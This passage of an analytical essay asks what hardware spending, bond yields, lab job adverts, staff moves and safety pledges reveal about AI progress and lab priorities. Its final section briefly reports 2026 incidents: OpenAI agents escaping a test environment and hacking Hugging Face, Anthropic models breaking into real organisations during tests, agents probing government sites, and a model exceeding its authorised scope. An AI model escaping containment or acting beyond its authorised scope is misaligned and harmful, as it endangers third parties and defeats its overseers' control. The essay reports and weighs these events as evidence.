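Companies can change their spending plans more easily than they can undo purchases. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Meta had spent $85.8 billion by the end of September, so it would have to spend at least $49 billion in the last quarter to reach the bottom of its planned range. That would be 41% more than it spent in the third quarter, when its spending rose by 12%. The $515 billion that the four companies had spent by September is therefore better evidence than the $720–740 billion they planned to spend over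 the year.

### From the buyers' belief to a forecast

Brendan Halstead put a 60% chance on the automated coder arriving by the end of 2029. The automated coder is the AI Futures Project's term for an AI that a leading AI company would value more than all its human software engineers. Halstead presumably knew about the spending on hardware, but suppose a forecaster had reached 60% without knowing about it.

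Suppose also that managers at the four companies would expect an automated coder by then in 70% of worlds where it arrives and 50% of worlds where it doesn't. Spending is evidence about its arrival only through what the managers believe, so the likelihood ratio can be at most 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. Even perfect proof that they expect it would raise the forecast only from 60% to 68%.

Spending is far from perfect proof. If 90% of managers with this belief would approve budgets of this size, and so would 60% of managers without it, the likelihood ratio for the hypothesis is

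(0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 1.08

and the forecast rises to 62%. If only 20% of managers without the belief would spend as much, the ratio is 1.25 and the forecast rises to 65%. The forecaster therefore needs to know how many other reasons there are to spend the money.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, tried to infer what the managers believe from their spending. They added Oracle to the four companies and estimated that the five would invest $2.45 trillion from 2024 to 2027. For that investment to break even, the AI sector's productivity would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7. They stress that this is the boom managers expect, and that it may not happen.

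Their model also gives a wide range of outcomes, with AI adding between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative economic growth by 2030. The range comes from an assumed 50% chance of another equally large jump in each of two later years, not from the investment figures, so the same spending is consistent with either end of the range.

### Other reasons to spend the same money

The companies may simply expect strong demand for products they already sell. Love and Soper (2026) report in *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* that sales at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew 48% in the third quarter and that Google's cloud sales more than doubled. Amazon told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald counted mentions of "superintelligence" in the companies' results and found none for Amazon or Alphabet.

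But the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, fell 70% in a year to $62 billion, and Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. The companies must expect much more business than they have now, but that could come from selling more of today's AI. Meta is relying more on technical progress. Its AI app Muse needs so much computing that Meta is counting on a more than tenfold improvement in cost efficiency within a year to make the app profitable.

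Fear of falling behind could also explain the spending. Suppose a company would lose $100 billion if it built data centres and AI disappointed, and $300 billion if it didn't build and AI succeeded. If p is its probability that AI will succeed, building is the better choice when 300p > 100(1 − p), or when p is above 25%. The company could therefore build even if it thought AI would probably disappoint, so its spending shows only that its p is above 25%.

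When several companies compete for one prize, each may also invest as if it will win. Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 paper by Dasgupta and Stiglitz, which showed that companies in such races can invest more in total than would be best for them as a group.

The companies may also be copying one another. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how sensible people can ignore their own evidence. Suppose four companies decide in turn whether to build. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time, and each can see the earlier decisions. The first company follows its own evidence and builds. The second also builds if its evidence is good, and tosses a coin if it is bad. Once both have built, the third and fourth should build even if their own evidence is bad, because the first two purchases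 outweigh it.

If the four buyers had decided separately, their purchases would have a combined likelihood ratio of (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30, in favour of building being the right choice. When they decide in sequence, the ratio is only about 3, because the last two purchases add no information.

Real companies revise their budgets every quarter and see sales figures that their rivals can't, so the right ratio is probably somewhere in between. But they also share customers. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 spending partly on orders from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both labs also buy computing from Amazon's rivals. If those two labs have overestimated their needs, several of the big hardware buyers will be wrong at the same time.

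A company that cut its hardware spending while others raised theirs would be more informative than another company raising its spending. Microsoft's October cut doesn't count, since the company blamed late deliveries rather than weaker demand.

### Who loses money if the bet fails

A company needs less confidence to build if someone else will bear part of the loss. In the example above, the company builds if it gives AI more than a 25% chance of success. That threshold falls to 14% if others would bear half of the $100 billion loss, and to 6% if they would bear four-fifths.

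Meta has moved some of its construction into off-balance-sheet vehicles, which are separate companies that own the assets and raise most of the money. It holds 20% of two such projects, in Louisiana and Texas, which together are expected to cost $41 billion. Meta will contribute 20% of that, about $8 billion, and lease the Louisiana site from 2029 and the Texas site from 2028. Fitzgerald wasn't sure whether even the $8 billion would appear in Meta's reported capital expenditure.

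The Louisiana lease also gives Meta something much like a right to cancel. When Meta announced the project in October 2025, it described a first term of four years with options to extend. But Meta also guaranteed part of the site's value for the first 16 years, and may owe a capped payment if it leaves. So its financial exposure is larger than its 20% stake suggests, though smaller than if it owned the whole site.

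An ordinary lease is a weaker signal than ownership because the tenant can leave when the lease ends. Leases are still large obligations, though, and a forecaster who looked only at capital expenditure would miss them. By March 2026 Microsoft had signed leases worth $196.6 billion that had not yet started, up from $92.7 billion nine months earlier. Alphabet has $924 billion in purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital expenditure for 2026, but the total doesn't show how much Alphabet would owe if it cancelled.

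In vendor financing, the seller helps the customer pay, for example with a loan or an investment. Nvidia's reported promise to cover up to $105 billion of lost value at OpenAI's Ohio site has a similar effect, because it makes others more willing to fund a site for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI is a more direct case, since OpenAI could spend the money on Nvidia's products. Such deals are better evidence of the seller's confidence than of the buyer's, and the seller has the extra motive of increasing its own sales.

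Buyers can also resell chips. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI hardware loses a quarter of its value each year, so a company that changed its mind after one year might recover three-quarters of the price. Resale protects a company if its own plans fail while others still want chips, but it gives much less protection if AI as a whole disappoints, because every company would then try to sell at once.

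Shareholders bear some of the loss in every case. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in market value in a day after it reported slower advertising growth and kept its spending plan. If its managers stick to similar plans for 2027 despite that reaction, their spending will be stronger evidence of what they believe.

### The fibre boom of the 1990s

Telecoms companies in the late 1990s spent heavily on fibre-optic cables for internet traffic that arrived much later than they expected. Wachter and Wachter put the peak of telecoms investment at about 1.5% of US GDP and the spending of the five AI companies at 2.4% in 2026, although the second figure includes spending abroad.

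Many cable builders and investors relied on a claim from UUNET, a subsidiary of the telecoms company WorldCom, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The US Department of Commerce repeated the claim in *The Emerging Digital Economy* (1998). But in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998), Coffman and Odlyzko estimated that traffic was doubling only about once a year. Over two years, the first rate would multiply traffic by almost 160 and the second by four.

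Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide cable network, and WorldCom both went bankrupt in 2002. WorldCom had falsified its accounts, so some signals from the period were dishonest. But companies had little reason to spend their own and their lenders' money on cables unless they expected the traffic. A forecaster who treated each new cable as separate evidence of demand would have counted the same wrong number many times.

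The internet became as important as the cable builders had hoped, and later traffic used much of the spare fibre. They were mainly wrong about the timing. Similarly, a collapse in AI spending would be evidence that companies had built too much too soon, but only weak evidence that AI will never reach a given capability.

### What bond investors seem to believe

Bond investors have money at stake but don't run data centres, so their beliefs could serve as a check on those of the chip buyers. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that investors who expected transformative AI would demand higher real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them, so borrowers would have to offer more to attract lenders. Share prices are harder to interpret, because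 rapid growth could raise them while a risk of extinction would lower them.

Chow and colleagues supported the theory with data on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, where higher real rates tended to come before faster growth. They concede that this is only a correlation. In the earlier blog post that became the paper, they argued that low 30- to 50-year rates meant either that transformative AI was a long way off or that markets were badly wrong.

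A third possibility is that investors give transformative AI a moderate chance. In May 2026 the real yield on 30-year US government bonds was 2.7%. Suppose the yield would be the same with no prospect of transformative AI, and that such AI would bring five years of 30% annual growth instead of 2%. In a simple model where a 1% rise in consumption makes each extra dollar worth 1% less, certainty about the boom would raise the yield to about 6.7%. A 20% chance would raise it only to 3.2%, because a bond's price is an average over possible futures, most of which have no boom.

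Other forces could easily hide a half-point change in interest rates. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026) explains that data-centre construction itself pushes rates up, while weaker investment in housing has been pushing them down. Low real rates are therefore strong evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth, but weak evidence that they have ruled it out.

Looking at how yields change around AI news avoids part of this problem, because many slow-moving influences stay roughly constant over a few weeks. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Simple versions of the theory predict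 that yields would rise if the releases made investors expect faster growth.

Andrews and Farboodi tested whether the falls could be chance by comparing them with changes around 5,000 randomly drawn sets of dates. Chance would produce a result this strong about 4% of the time within 15 trading days on either side of a release, after a correction for testing many bonds, and 13% of the time within 30 days. A second test, with different assumptions, gave 8% and 15%.

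Yields fell mostly around the 17 releases when forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their date for general AI closer. Yields showed no significant change around the other 13, when the forecasters moved it further away. This pattern makes a coincidence less likely, but it also makes the direction of the effect harder to explain. In the simplest model, each release would have lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or about 1.5 points over all 30. That would mean investors became much more pessimistic about growth mainly when AI was progressing faster than expected. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, had already found the size of the effect puzzling in an earlier version of the study.

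Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations in which investors are optimistic. One, from Kung, Lustig and Paron's *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), is that faster growth raises tax revenue far more than it raises government spending, so good news about AI makes government debt safer and lowers its yield. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US debt.

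Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this in the price of insurance against a US default, which didn't move consistently around the releases. Halperin's objection, from an interview that the economist Scott Sumner discusses on his blog, is that faster growth would also raise interest rates on new debt, and the US government has to replace its existing debt roughly every six years.

Whether expectations of AI raise or lower interest rates depends on a model's assumptions about who gains from AI. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), people save to control more of the future AI workforce, and one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. Andrews and Farboodi describe a later model by Maresca that can produce lower rates, because AI shifts wealth from people who rely on safe bonds to people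 who hold risky assets. Sumner doubts the assumptions about income distribution in models like this later one.

*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, from the investment firm PIMCO, covers 43 days with major model releases and also finds that long-term yields tended to fall around them. The two studies probably share many of their dates, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. Together they suggest that bond investors pay attention to AI progress. But if yields could fall whether investors expect more growth or less, the falls are little evidence of which they expect.

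### From computing power to capability

Hardware also affects capability directly, because labs use it to train and run their models. The middle-link limit doesn't apply here, since chips can help produce an automated coder whatever their buyers believe. But dollars are a poor measure of computing power. Wachter and Wachter cite estimates of $10 billion to $40 billion for a gigawatt of AI capacity. At the $12.5 billion they use in their own calculations, $730 billion would buy about 58 gigawatts, compared with about 18 at $40 billion. Some of the money also isn't for AI, since Amazon's total includes warehouses.

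A more capable model does not always need a larger training run. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, an earlier model that did worse on many tests. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training, the stage that improves a model after it has learned from a large body of text, and could do this faster with a smaller model. A forecaster who judged the two models only by the size of their training runs would have ranked them in the wrong order. Epoch AI expected the computing power used for training to rise again, probably with GPT-6.

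A forecaster who already accounted for the January spending plans should respond only to what has changed since. The midpoint of the October plans is about 14% above the January total, or roughly a fifth of a doubling. If doubling the year's spending would bring the automated coder forward by six months, this increase would bring it forward by about five weeks. If some of the extra spending reflects higher prices for chips or construction, the change should be smaller.

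## What can hiring reveal about a lab's plans?

A lab can use the same chips for almost any kind of AI, but it has little use for a camera engineer unless it is making something with a camera. Job adverts can therefore reveal plans that hardware spending can't. Epoch AI's *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) examined the open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026.

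### Sales, devices, robots and chips

Sales and related roles grew within a year from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic, and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Roles for technical staff who help customers use AI rose from 5% to 11% at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. Denain and Hutcheson took this as a sign that customers were struggling to make full use of the products. But the labs would also hire such staff if personal help won them bigger contracts.

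The adverts were more revealing about new products and equipment.

| Lab | Open roles | What Denain and Hutcheson concluded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 for a consumer device | A portable device with a camera, which runs AI on its own chip |
| OpenAI | 7 in robotics | Training in simulation, some soft parts, growing production |
| OpenAI | 21 in chip development | An in-house chip programme |
| Google DeepMind | 9 in robotics | A humanoid robot with dexterous hands |
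| Google DeepMind | 2 for extended-reality glasses | Voice commands as a main way to control them |
| Anthropic | None in chip development | No chip programme of its own |

The 21 chip roles were 3% of OpenAI's listings, so the company had about 700 open roles in total.

### Why a cheap advert can be informative

Posting a job costs almost nothing. *Why is it so hard to find a job now?* (Ng, 2024) compares ten popular job sites, eight of which let employers post at least one advert free. An advert also doesn't bind the employer to hire anyone. By those measures it is cheap talk, but its main audience is the people the lab wants to recruit. A lab that needs robot engineers but advertises for camera engineers will get the wrong applicants and waste its staff's time on interviews. The conflict of interest between the lab and its applicants, b in Crawford and Sobel's model, is therefore close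 to zero. In Axios' *Help wanted* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson gave much the same reason for the company's unusually specific safety job titles, saying they name the exact harm because Anthropic needs the right candidates.

This reasoning applies to the skills listed in an advert, but not to the boasts around them, which are there to impress applicants. It may also weaken as more outsiders read the adverts. Epoch AI now keeps a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to its *Leading AI companies*. A lab that knows this could write vaguer adverts or recruit more quietly.

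### What a count of adverts leaves out

Denain and Hutcheson point out that one advert for a research engineer may lead to ten hires, one or none. A single day's listings also overrepresent jobs that are hard to fill. If one kind of job takes six months to fill and another takes one month, the first will appear six times as often in those listings, even if the lab hires equal numbers of both.

Shares can also mislead. Suppose a lab increases its open sales roles from 66 to 117 over a year while keeping 300 other roles open. The sales share of its openings rises from 18% to 28%, as OpenAI's did, and the research share falls even though the lab has not cut any research roles.

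Research made up only 7% of OpenAI's open roles and 12% of Anthropic's, but labs often approach well-known researchers without advertising a role. These percentages therefore understate the labs' research hiring by an amount that outsiders can't measure.

### How many adverts are ghost jobs?

A "ghost job" is a job that an employer advertises without intending to fill. The hiring platform Greenhouse classed about 19% of its clients' adverts in the second quarter of 2026 as ghost jobs, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Ghost Job’ Ads Are Getting So Bad*. Greenhouse counted any advert that drew at least one application but led to no hiring activity, such as a test or a scheduled interview.

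Ng's estimate of "up to 21%" does not independently confirm Greenhouse's figure, because it measures something different. Ng had a language model label 2,000 interview reviews from the website Glassdoor, trained a smaller model on those labels and applied it to 269,347 reviews. The reviewers had generally reached an interview, so Greenhouse would not have counted most of these jobs as ghosts. The smaller model also flagged about 75% of all negative reviews, so it may partly have been detecting bad interviews. A keyword search of the same reviews gave 1.6%.

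Ng preferred the higher figure partly because it was closer to a statistic from the chief economist of Revelio Labs, a jobs-data firm, that half of postings lead to no hire. But Revelio Labs' *Ghost Jobs* (2023) measured hires per posting, which fell from 0.75 in 2018 to below 0.5 in 2023, and a shortage of workers would also lower that ratio. A commentator told the Society for Human Resource Management that employers may also give a job to an internal candidate or forget to take the advert down. Surveys of applicants don't provide a better base rate. In an August 2026 survey, 86% had seen an advert they suspected was a ghost job, but ConsumerAffairs' *‘Ghost jobs’ leave applicants questioning which employers are actually hiring* notes that nobody checked the suspicions.

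Greenhouse's figure of about 20% is therefore the best starting point, though employers vary widely. In 2024 about 15% of Greenhouse's clients regularly posted ghost jobs, and half of those clients' adverts went unfilled, according to Entrepreneur's *‘More Soul-Crushing Than Ever’*. None of these sources gives a separate rate for AI labs.

Ghost jobs distort counts of openings more than evidence about what products a lab is planning. If a fifth of OpenAI's 15 device adverts were ghosts, 12 would still be real. A lab with no hardware plans also has little reason to keep even a dormant advert for a camera engineer. The share of ghost jobs matters more for sales roles, which a growing company may advertise all year in case a good candidate turns up.

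### What Chinese adverts show about Nvidia

*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, June 2026) applied the same approach to DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba, partly to find out whether these companies still depended on Nvidia's chips.

ByteDance advertised for an engineer to speed up its main system for running language models, using Nvidia's CUDA software and a code library designed for Nvidia chips. A company without such chips would have no reason to ask for this, so the advert is close to proof that ByteDance uses some. In another advert, ByteDance gave priority to people who knew Ascend and Cambricon, two Chinese lines of chips, which suggests it was also exploring alternatives.

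Neither advert shows how much of the computing each kind of chip does. ByteDance would probably want the CUDA engineer whether Nvidia chips did 90% of its computing or 40%, so the likelihood ratio between those two cases is near 1. Wu and colleagues guess that Chinese labs often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pre-train large ones. Z.ai claimed in an advert that it had trained its image model GLM-Image entirely on domestic chips, but this was a boast to applicants, and the model is probably 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest ones.

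The startups' job adverts matched their sources of revenue. Z.ai advertised mainly for salespeople to work with business customers, and it earned 73.7% of its 2025 revenue by running models on customers' own infrastructure. MiniMax advertised mainly for marketers, and about 70% of its revenue came from consumer products. This is encouraging for the method, but it shows only that adverts reflect a company's existing business, and predicting a new business is harder.

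A missing advert is harder to interpret. Epoch AI warns that a company with no adverts in a field may already have a team working on it. A lack of adverts in a field is also weaker evidence when the company has few adverts overall. DeepSeek had only 47, none of them in robotics. If each advert at a company with a robotics programme had a 1% chance of being for that programme, 47 adverts would include none for it 62% of the time. With 700 adverts, like OpenAI's, that would happen less than 0.1% of the time.

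### How the product predictions have fared

OpenAI's consumer device is the clearest test so far. *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (Constantin, 2026) relays a July 2026 Bloomberg report that the device would be a screenless speaker with a camera, a battery and moving parts. That fits the portable device with a camera that Denain and Hutcheson had described, but the report is unconfirmed and the speaker is not due until 2027. It's also unclear how much computing the speaker will do itself, according to New Atlas' *OpenAI's Jony Ive-designed AI device targets home use*, so the prediction that it would run AI on its own chip remains open.

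The Information had already described a speaker with a camera in February, according to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026). The later adverts made that leak more credible because OpenAI wrote them itself.

However, the adverts were not enough to identify the product. OpenAI is also reportedly developing a phone. MacRumors' *OpenAI's First Devices* (2026) describes an image signal processor (ISP) as the phone's main known feature, and one of the 15 adverts was for a "Camera ISP Software Engineer". A forecaster could have used the adverts to predict that OpenAI was working on a portable device with a camera, but would have learned little about whether it was a speaker or a phone. The first OpenAI hardware to go on sale was the Codex Micro, a 13-key keyboard for controlling coding agents, which Denain and Hutcheson had not predicted.

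The conclusion about Anthropic's chips looks less secure than it did in March. By July, Anthropic was in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip, according to a headline in The Information. The report is unconfirmed, and Anthropic may have had no chip programme in March. But a company can start such talks before it advertises for a chip team, so the absence of adverts was weaker evidence about Anthropic's plans than about its work at the time.

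### Will OpenAI sell a robot?

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether OpenAI will sell a robot under its own name by March 2029 or is only exploring robotics. She starts with a 15% chance of a sale, then considers the evidence one item at a time, judging each item only among labs that also fit the earlier ones. The percentages are her guesses.

| Evidence | Chance if the lab will sell a robot | Chance if it is only exploring | Ratio |
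|---|---|---|---|
| At least seven robotics adverts | 80% | 50% | 1.6 |
| A hint that production is growing | 50% | 25% | 2.0 |
| No adverts for people to certify, sell or repair robots | 75% | 95% | 0.79 |

The third row draws on a list of 11 OpenAI roles in humanoid.guide's *OpenAI robotics hiring expands, raising stakes for humanoids*. The list includes an actuator designer, a simulation engineer and a 3D-printing technician, roles that a research project would also need. None of the roles involves certifying, selling or repairing robots, but a lab up to three years from a sale may not have started hiring for that work.

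The combined ratio is about 2.5, which raises her forecast from 15% to 31%. The hint about production is the weakest item, because a lab that is only exploring may also build more robots to collect training data. Without that item, the ratio falls to 1.3 and the forecast to 18%.

Her table also shows that she should watch for OpenAI advertising for people to certify, sell or repair robots. One such advert would be stronger evidence than all seven she started with. It would change the third ratio to 25%/5% = 5 and raise her forecast to 74%.

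The same seven adverts are much stronger evidence that OpenAI has a robotics programme at all. If 55% of labs with a programme would post that many, and 1% of labs without one would, the likelihood ratio is 55.

### Offers, headcounts and departures

| Evidence | Who bears a cost | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Advert | The lab, but only a little staff time | The text and how long it stays up |
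| Accepted offer | The lab pays a salary, and the recruit gives up another job | Often the recruit's name, seldom the pay |
| Team headcount | The lab pays salaries for as long as the team exists | Usually only estimates from staff profiles |
| Departure | The lab loses expertise, and the leaver may lose shares not yet earned | That the person left, but seldom why |

OpenAI's hardware project shows how much stronger accepted offers can be than job adverts as evidence of a lab's plans. By July 2026 more than 400 former Apple employees had joined the company, according to MacRumors, including the senior designers Evans Hankey and Tang Tan. Some of the 400 may work on software, but OpenAI would have little use for so many experienced hardware designers if it weren't serious about devices.

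Apple responded by offering its iPhone product design team bonuses of up to $400,000 in restricted stock, which employees usually receive only if they stay. The bonuses are good evidence that Apple wanted to keep these people and some evidence that it took OpenAI's recruiting seriously, but weak evidence about whether OpenAI's devices will be good. Apple also sued OpenAI on 10 July over alleged theft of trade secrets, and the Bloomberg reporter Mark Gurman argues that the case is deterring Apple engineers from interviewing with OpenAI. If so, a fall in hiring from Apple would be poor evidence that OpenAI had lost interest in hardware.

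High pay can also mean a company is struggling to keep its staff. Fortune (2025) described labs using very high pay and strict non-compete agreements to keep elite researchers, while the investment firm SignalFire found that engineers were more likely to leave OpenAI and DeepMind for Anthropic than to move the other way. A forecaster who saw only the pay might have mistaken a retention problem for a new research priority.

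Individual departures are easy to overrate because the press covers famous researchers who leave and ignores everyone who stays. Keenable's *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* lists 33 publicly reported moves between five labs from January 2025 to August 2026, a list it describes as conservative. Suppose 15% of a lab's researchers leave in a normal year. A team of 20 would lose three on average and have a 7% chance of losing six or more. If a team that had lost its leaders' support had a 40% chance of losing that many, six or more departures would have a likelihood ratio of about 6. A single departure would have a ratio close to 1, unless the person explained the decision and gave up something valuable to leave.

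People often judge a lab's priorities by its safety team. In July 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic was hiring specialists to prevent catastrophic misuse of its models, with pay in the middle to upper $200,000s. A hundred people at $270,000 each would cost $27 million a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI, so those salaries would equal about six hours of that spending. A lab that cared little about safety could easily afford them. The team's share of research staff and its power to delay a release would be better evidence of Anthropic's priorities, but outsiders can rarely observe either.

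Closing a safety team is stronger evidence of a lab's priorities than hiring for one. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team and its Superalignment team, which it had promised computing power for research on controlling AI smarter than people.

Companies also reorganise for ordinary reasons. If 30% of labs that had downgraded safety would disband a safety team in a given year, and 10% of other labs would, the likelihood ratio is 3. It would be lower if most of the researchers continued the same work in other teams, and higher if they left or moved to product development.

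## Do labs' safety pledges predict what they do?

Outsiders can rarely see how much power a lab's safety team has, so they often judge labs by their promises. Groups of AI companies made safety promises to governments at the White House in 2023, in Seoul in 2024 and at the White House again in September 2026. Individual labs have also made promises, and some of these are old enough to compare with what the labs later did.

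### The 2023 White House commitments

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies promised the White House, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, to publish what the models can do, and to protect model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run the model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked each company against them, using evidence the company had published by the end of 2024.

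The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Average scores also varied considerably between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and other proof of where content came from | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
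| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Testing models for dangerous behaviour | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the paper's abstract gives 17% and its results section gives 23%. The whole difference comes from the software company Palantir, whose score is zero in one place and 100% in another. On either figure, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that counted.

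The 92% figure is inflated because companies that make no audio or images met most of those indicators automatically. Companies did best on the promises that suited their business. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which they would want to advertise anyway, but only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority.

These scores measure disclosure, so a forecaster can't read them as rates of kept promises. A zero means the researchers found no public proof, and a company might keep its security measures secret for good reasons. Suppose 30% of companies with strong protection for their weights publish proof of it, and 5% of companies with weak protection publish something that passes for proof. Silence then favours weak protection by a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4. The scoring could also be generous. Meta earned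 the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

The study also has no comparison group, so it can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio for signing. Eight of the 16 signers had published evidence that outsiders tested their models. Suppose four of 16 similar companies that never signed had also published such evidence. Then 8 of the 12 companies with evidence would be signers, compared with 8 of the 20 without it, and signing would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 as evidence that a company uses outside testers. If eight of the non-signers had published such evidence, the ratio would be 1.

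Among the signers, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. All 16 had made much the same promises, so a forecaster would have learned more from a company's earlier disclosures than from whether it had signed.

### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024 another group of 16 companies, which overlapped with the first, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a lab will test for and how it will respond. They also promised not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

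METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists ten of the 16 companies (63%) as having published a safety policy by March 2025, including a draft from xAI, Elon Musk's lab. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind had done so a few days before the summit. Of the 13 companies that had yet to publish one, seven (54%) did. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, concluded that the companies had fallen short.

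The deadline seems to have had an effect. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks in the days before the Paris summit, timing that is hard to explain otherwise. The promise not to build systems that are too risky had no date, and each company decides for itself what counts as sufficient mitigation. The number of published frameworks is therefore weak evidence of whether the signers will keep this harder promise.

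### OpenAI's 20% and Anthropic's pause

In July 2023 OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years for the research its Superalignment team was set up to do. The 20% applies only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If a lab's computing power triples every year, 20% of one year's capacity is less than 7% of the next year's and about 2% of the year after that. OpenAI also didn't say how it would count the computing power or how much the team would get each year.

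OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, wrote when he resigned that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never came close to the promised share. OpenAI could still argue that alignment work elsewhere in the company counts, and the four years don't end until July 2027. A forecaster could reasonably think OpenAI broke the promise in spirit, but a forecasting question about whether it kept the promise to the letter may never have a clear answer.

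Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The third version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that requirement. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic said that if careful developers paused alone, developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models.

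That argument may be right, but it could have been made just as well in 2023. The difference is that Anthropic now had more to lose by keeping its promise. A lab gives up little by promising to pause when dangerous models are years away, but pausing is a much bigger sacrifice once they are close and rivals are equally advanced. This is the power shift problem that Patell and Guest describe for states. A forecaster in 2023 should have asked how much Anthropic would lose by pausing when the policy required it, and should have noted that nobody outside the company could stop it from rewriting the policy first.

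A promise that its maker can rewrite becomes less reliable over time, even if the maker was sincere. If 15% of the safety policies that still contain a key promise lose it each year, only about 44% will still contain it after five years.

### What restraint cost in 2026

Labs also held back in 2026 in ways that slowed them down and reduced their sales. Most of these cases followed a July incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

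| Act of restraint | Likely cost | Another possible motive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until 28 August | Later models | Closing the gaps that had let agents escape |
| Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside cyber tests | Slower training, less outside testing | Its own models had broken into real organisations during tests |
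| OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models in September | Later models, idle researchers | Avoiding another incident while regulators were watching |
| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Lost sales | Customers would not want a model that exceeds its instructions |

The first case comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Associated Press covered OpenAI's September pause in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), and the Wall Street Journal first reported the shelved model.

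A lab that pauses one kind of training can use the chips to serve customers or run other experiments, so the pause costs less than it seems to, and the main loss is time. Shelving a release also loses sales. The Business Times reported in August that OpenAI's revenue had passed $40 billion a year. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised that by 5%, OpenAI loses about $170 million in revenue for each month without it. The 5% is a guess, but a safety pledge costs almost nothing by comparison.

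OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is still only moderate evidence that it puts safety before profit. The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, which is a commercial problem as well as a danger, so OpenAI could have shelved it for either reason. If 80% of labs that put safety first would shelve such a model, and 50% of other labs would too, the likelihood ratio is 1.6. If 95% of the first group and 90% of the second would sign a safety pledge, the likelihood ratio for signing is less than 1.1.

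All four cases came after something had gone wrong, in tests or outside them. They are evidence that labs will stop when a failure is obvious, but much weaker evidence that a lab would stop in advance because its safeguards might not be good enough, which is what Anthropic had promised. Anthropic also paused about six months after dropping that promise in February, so a forecaster who took the change to mean it would never pause would have been wrong.

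### Employee-like access

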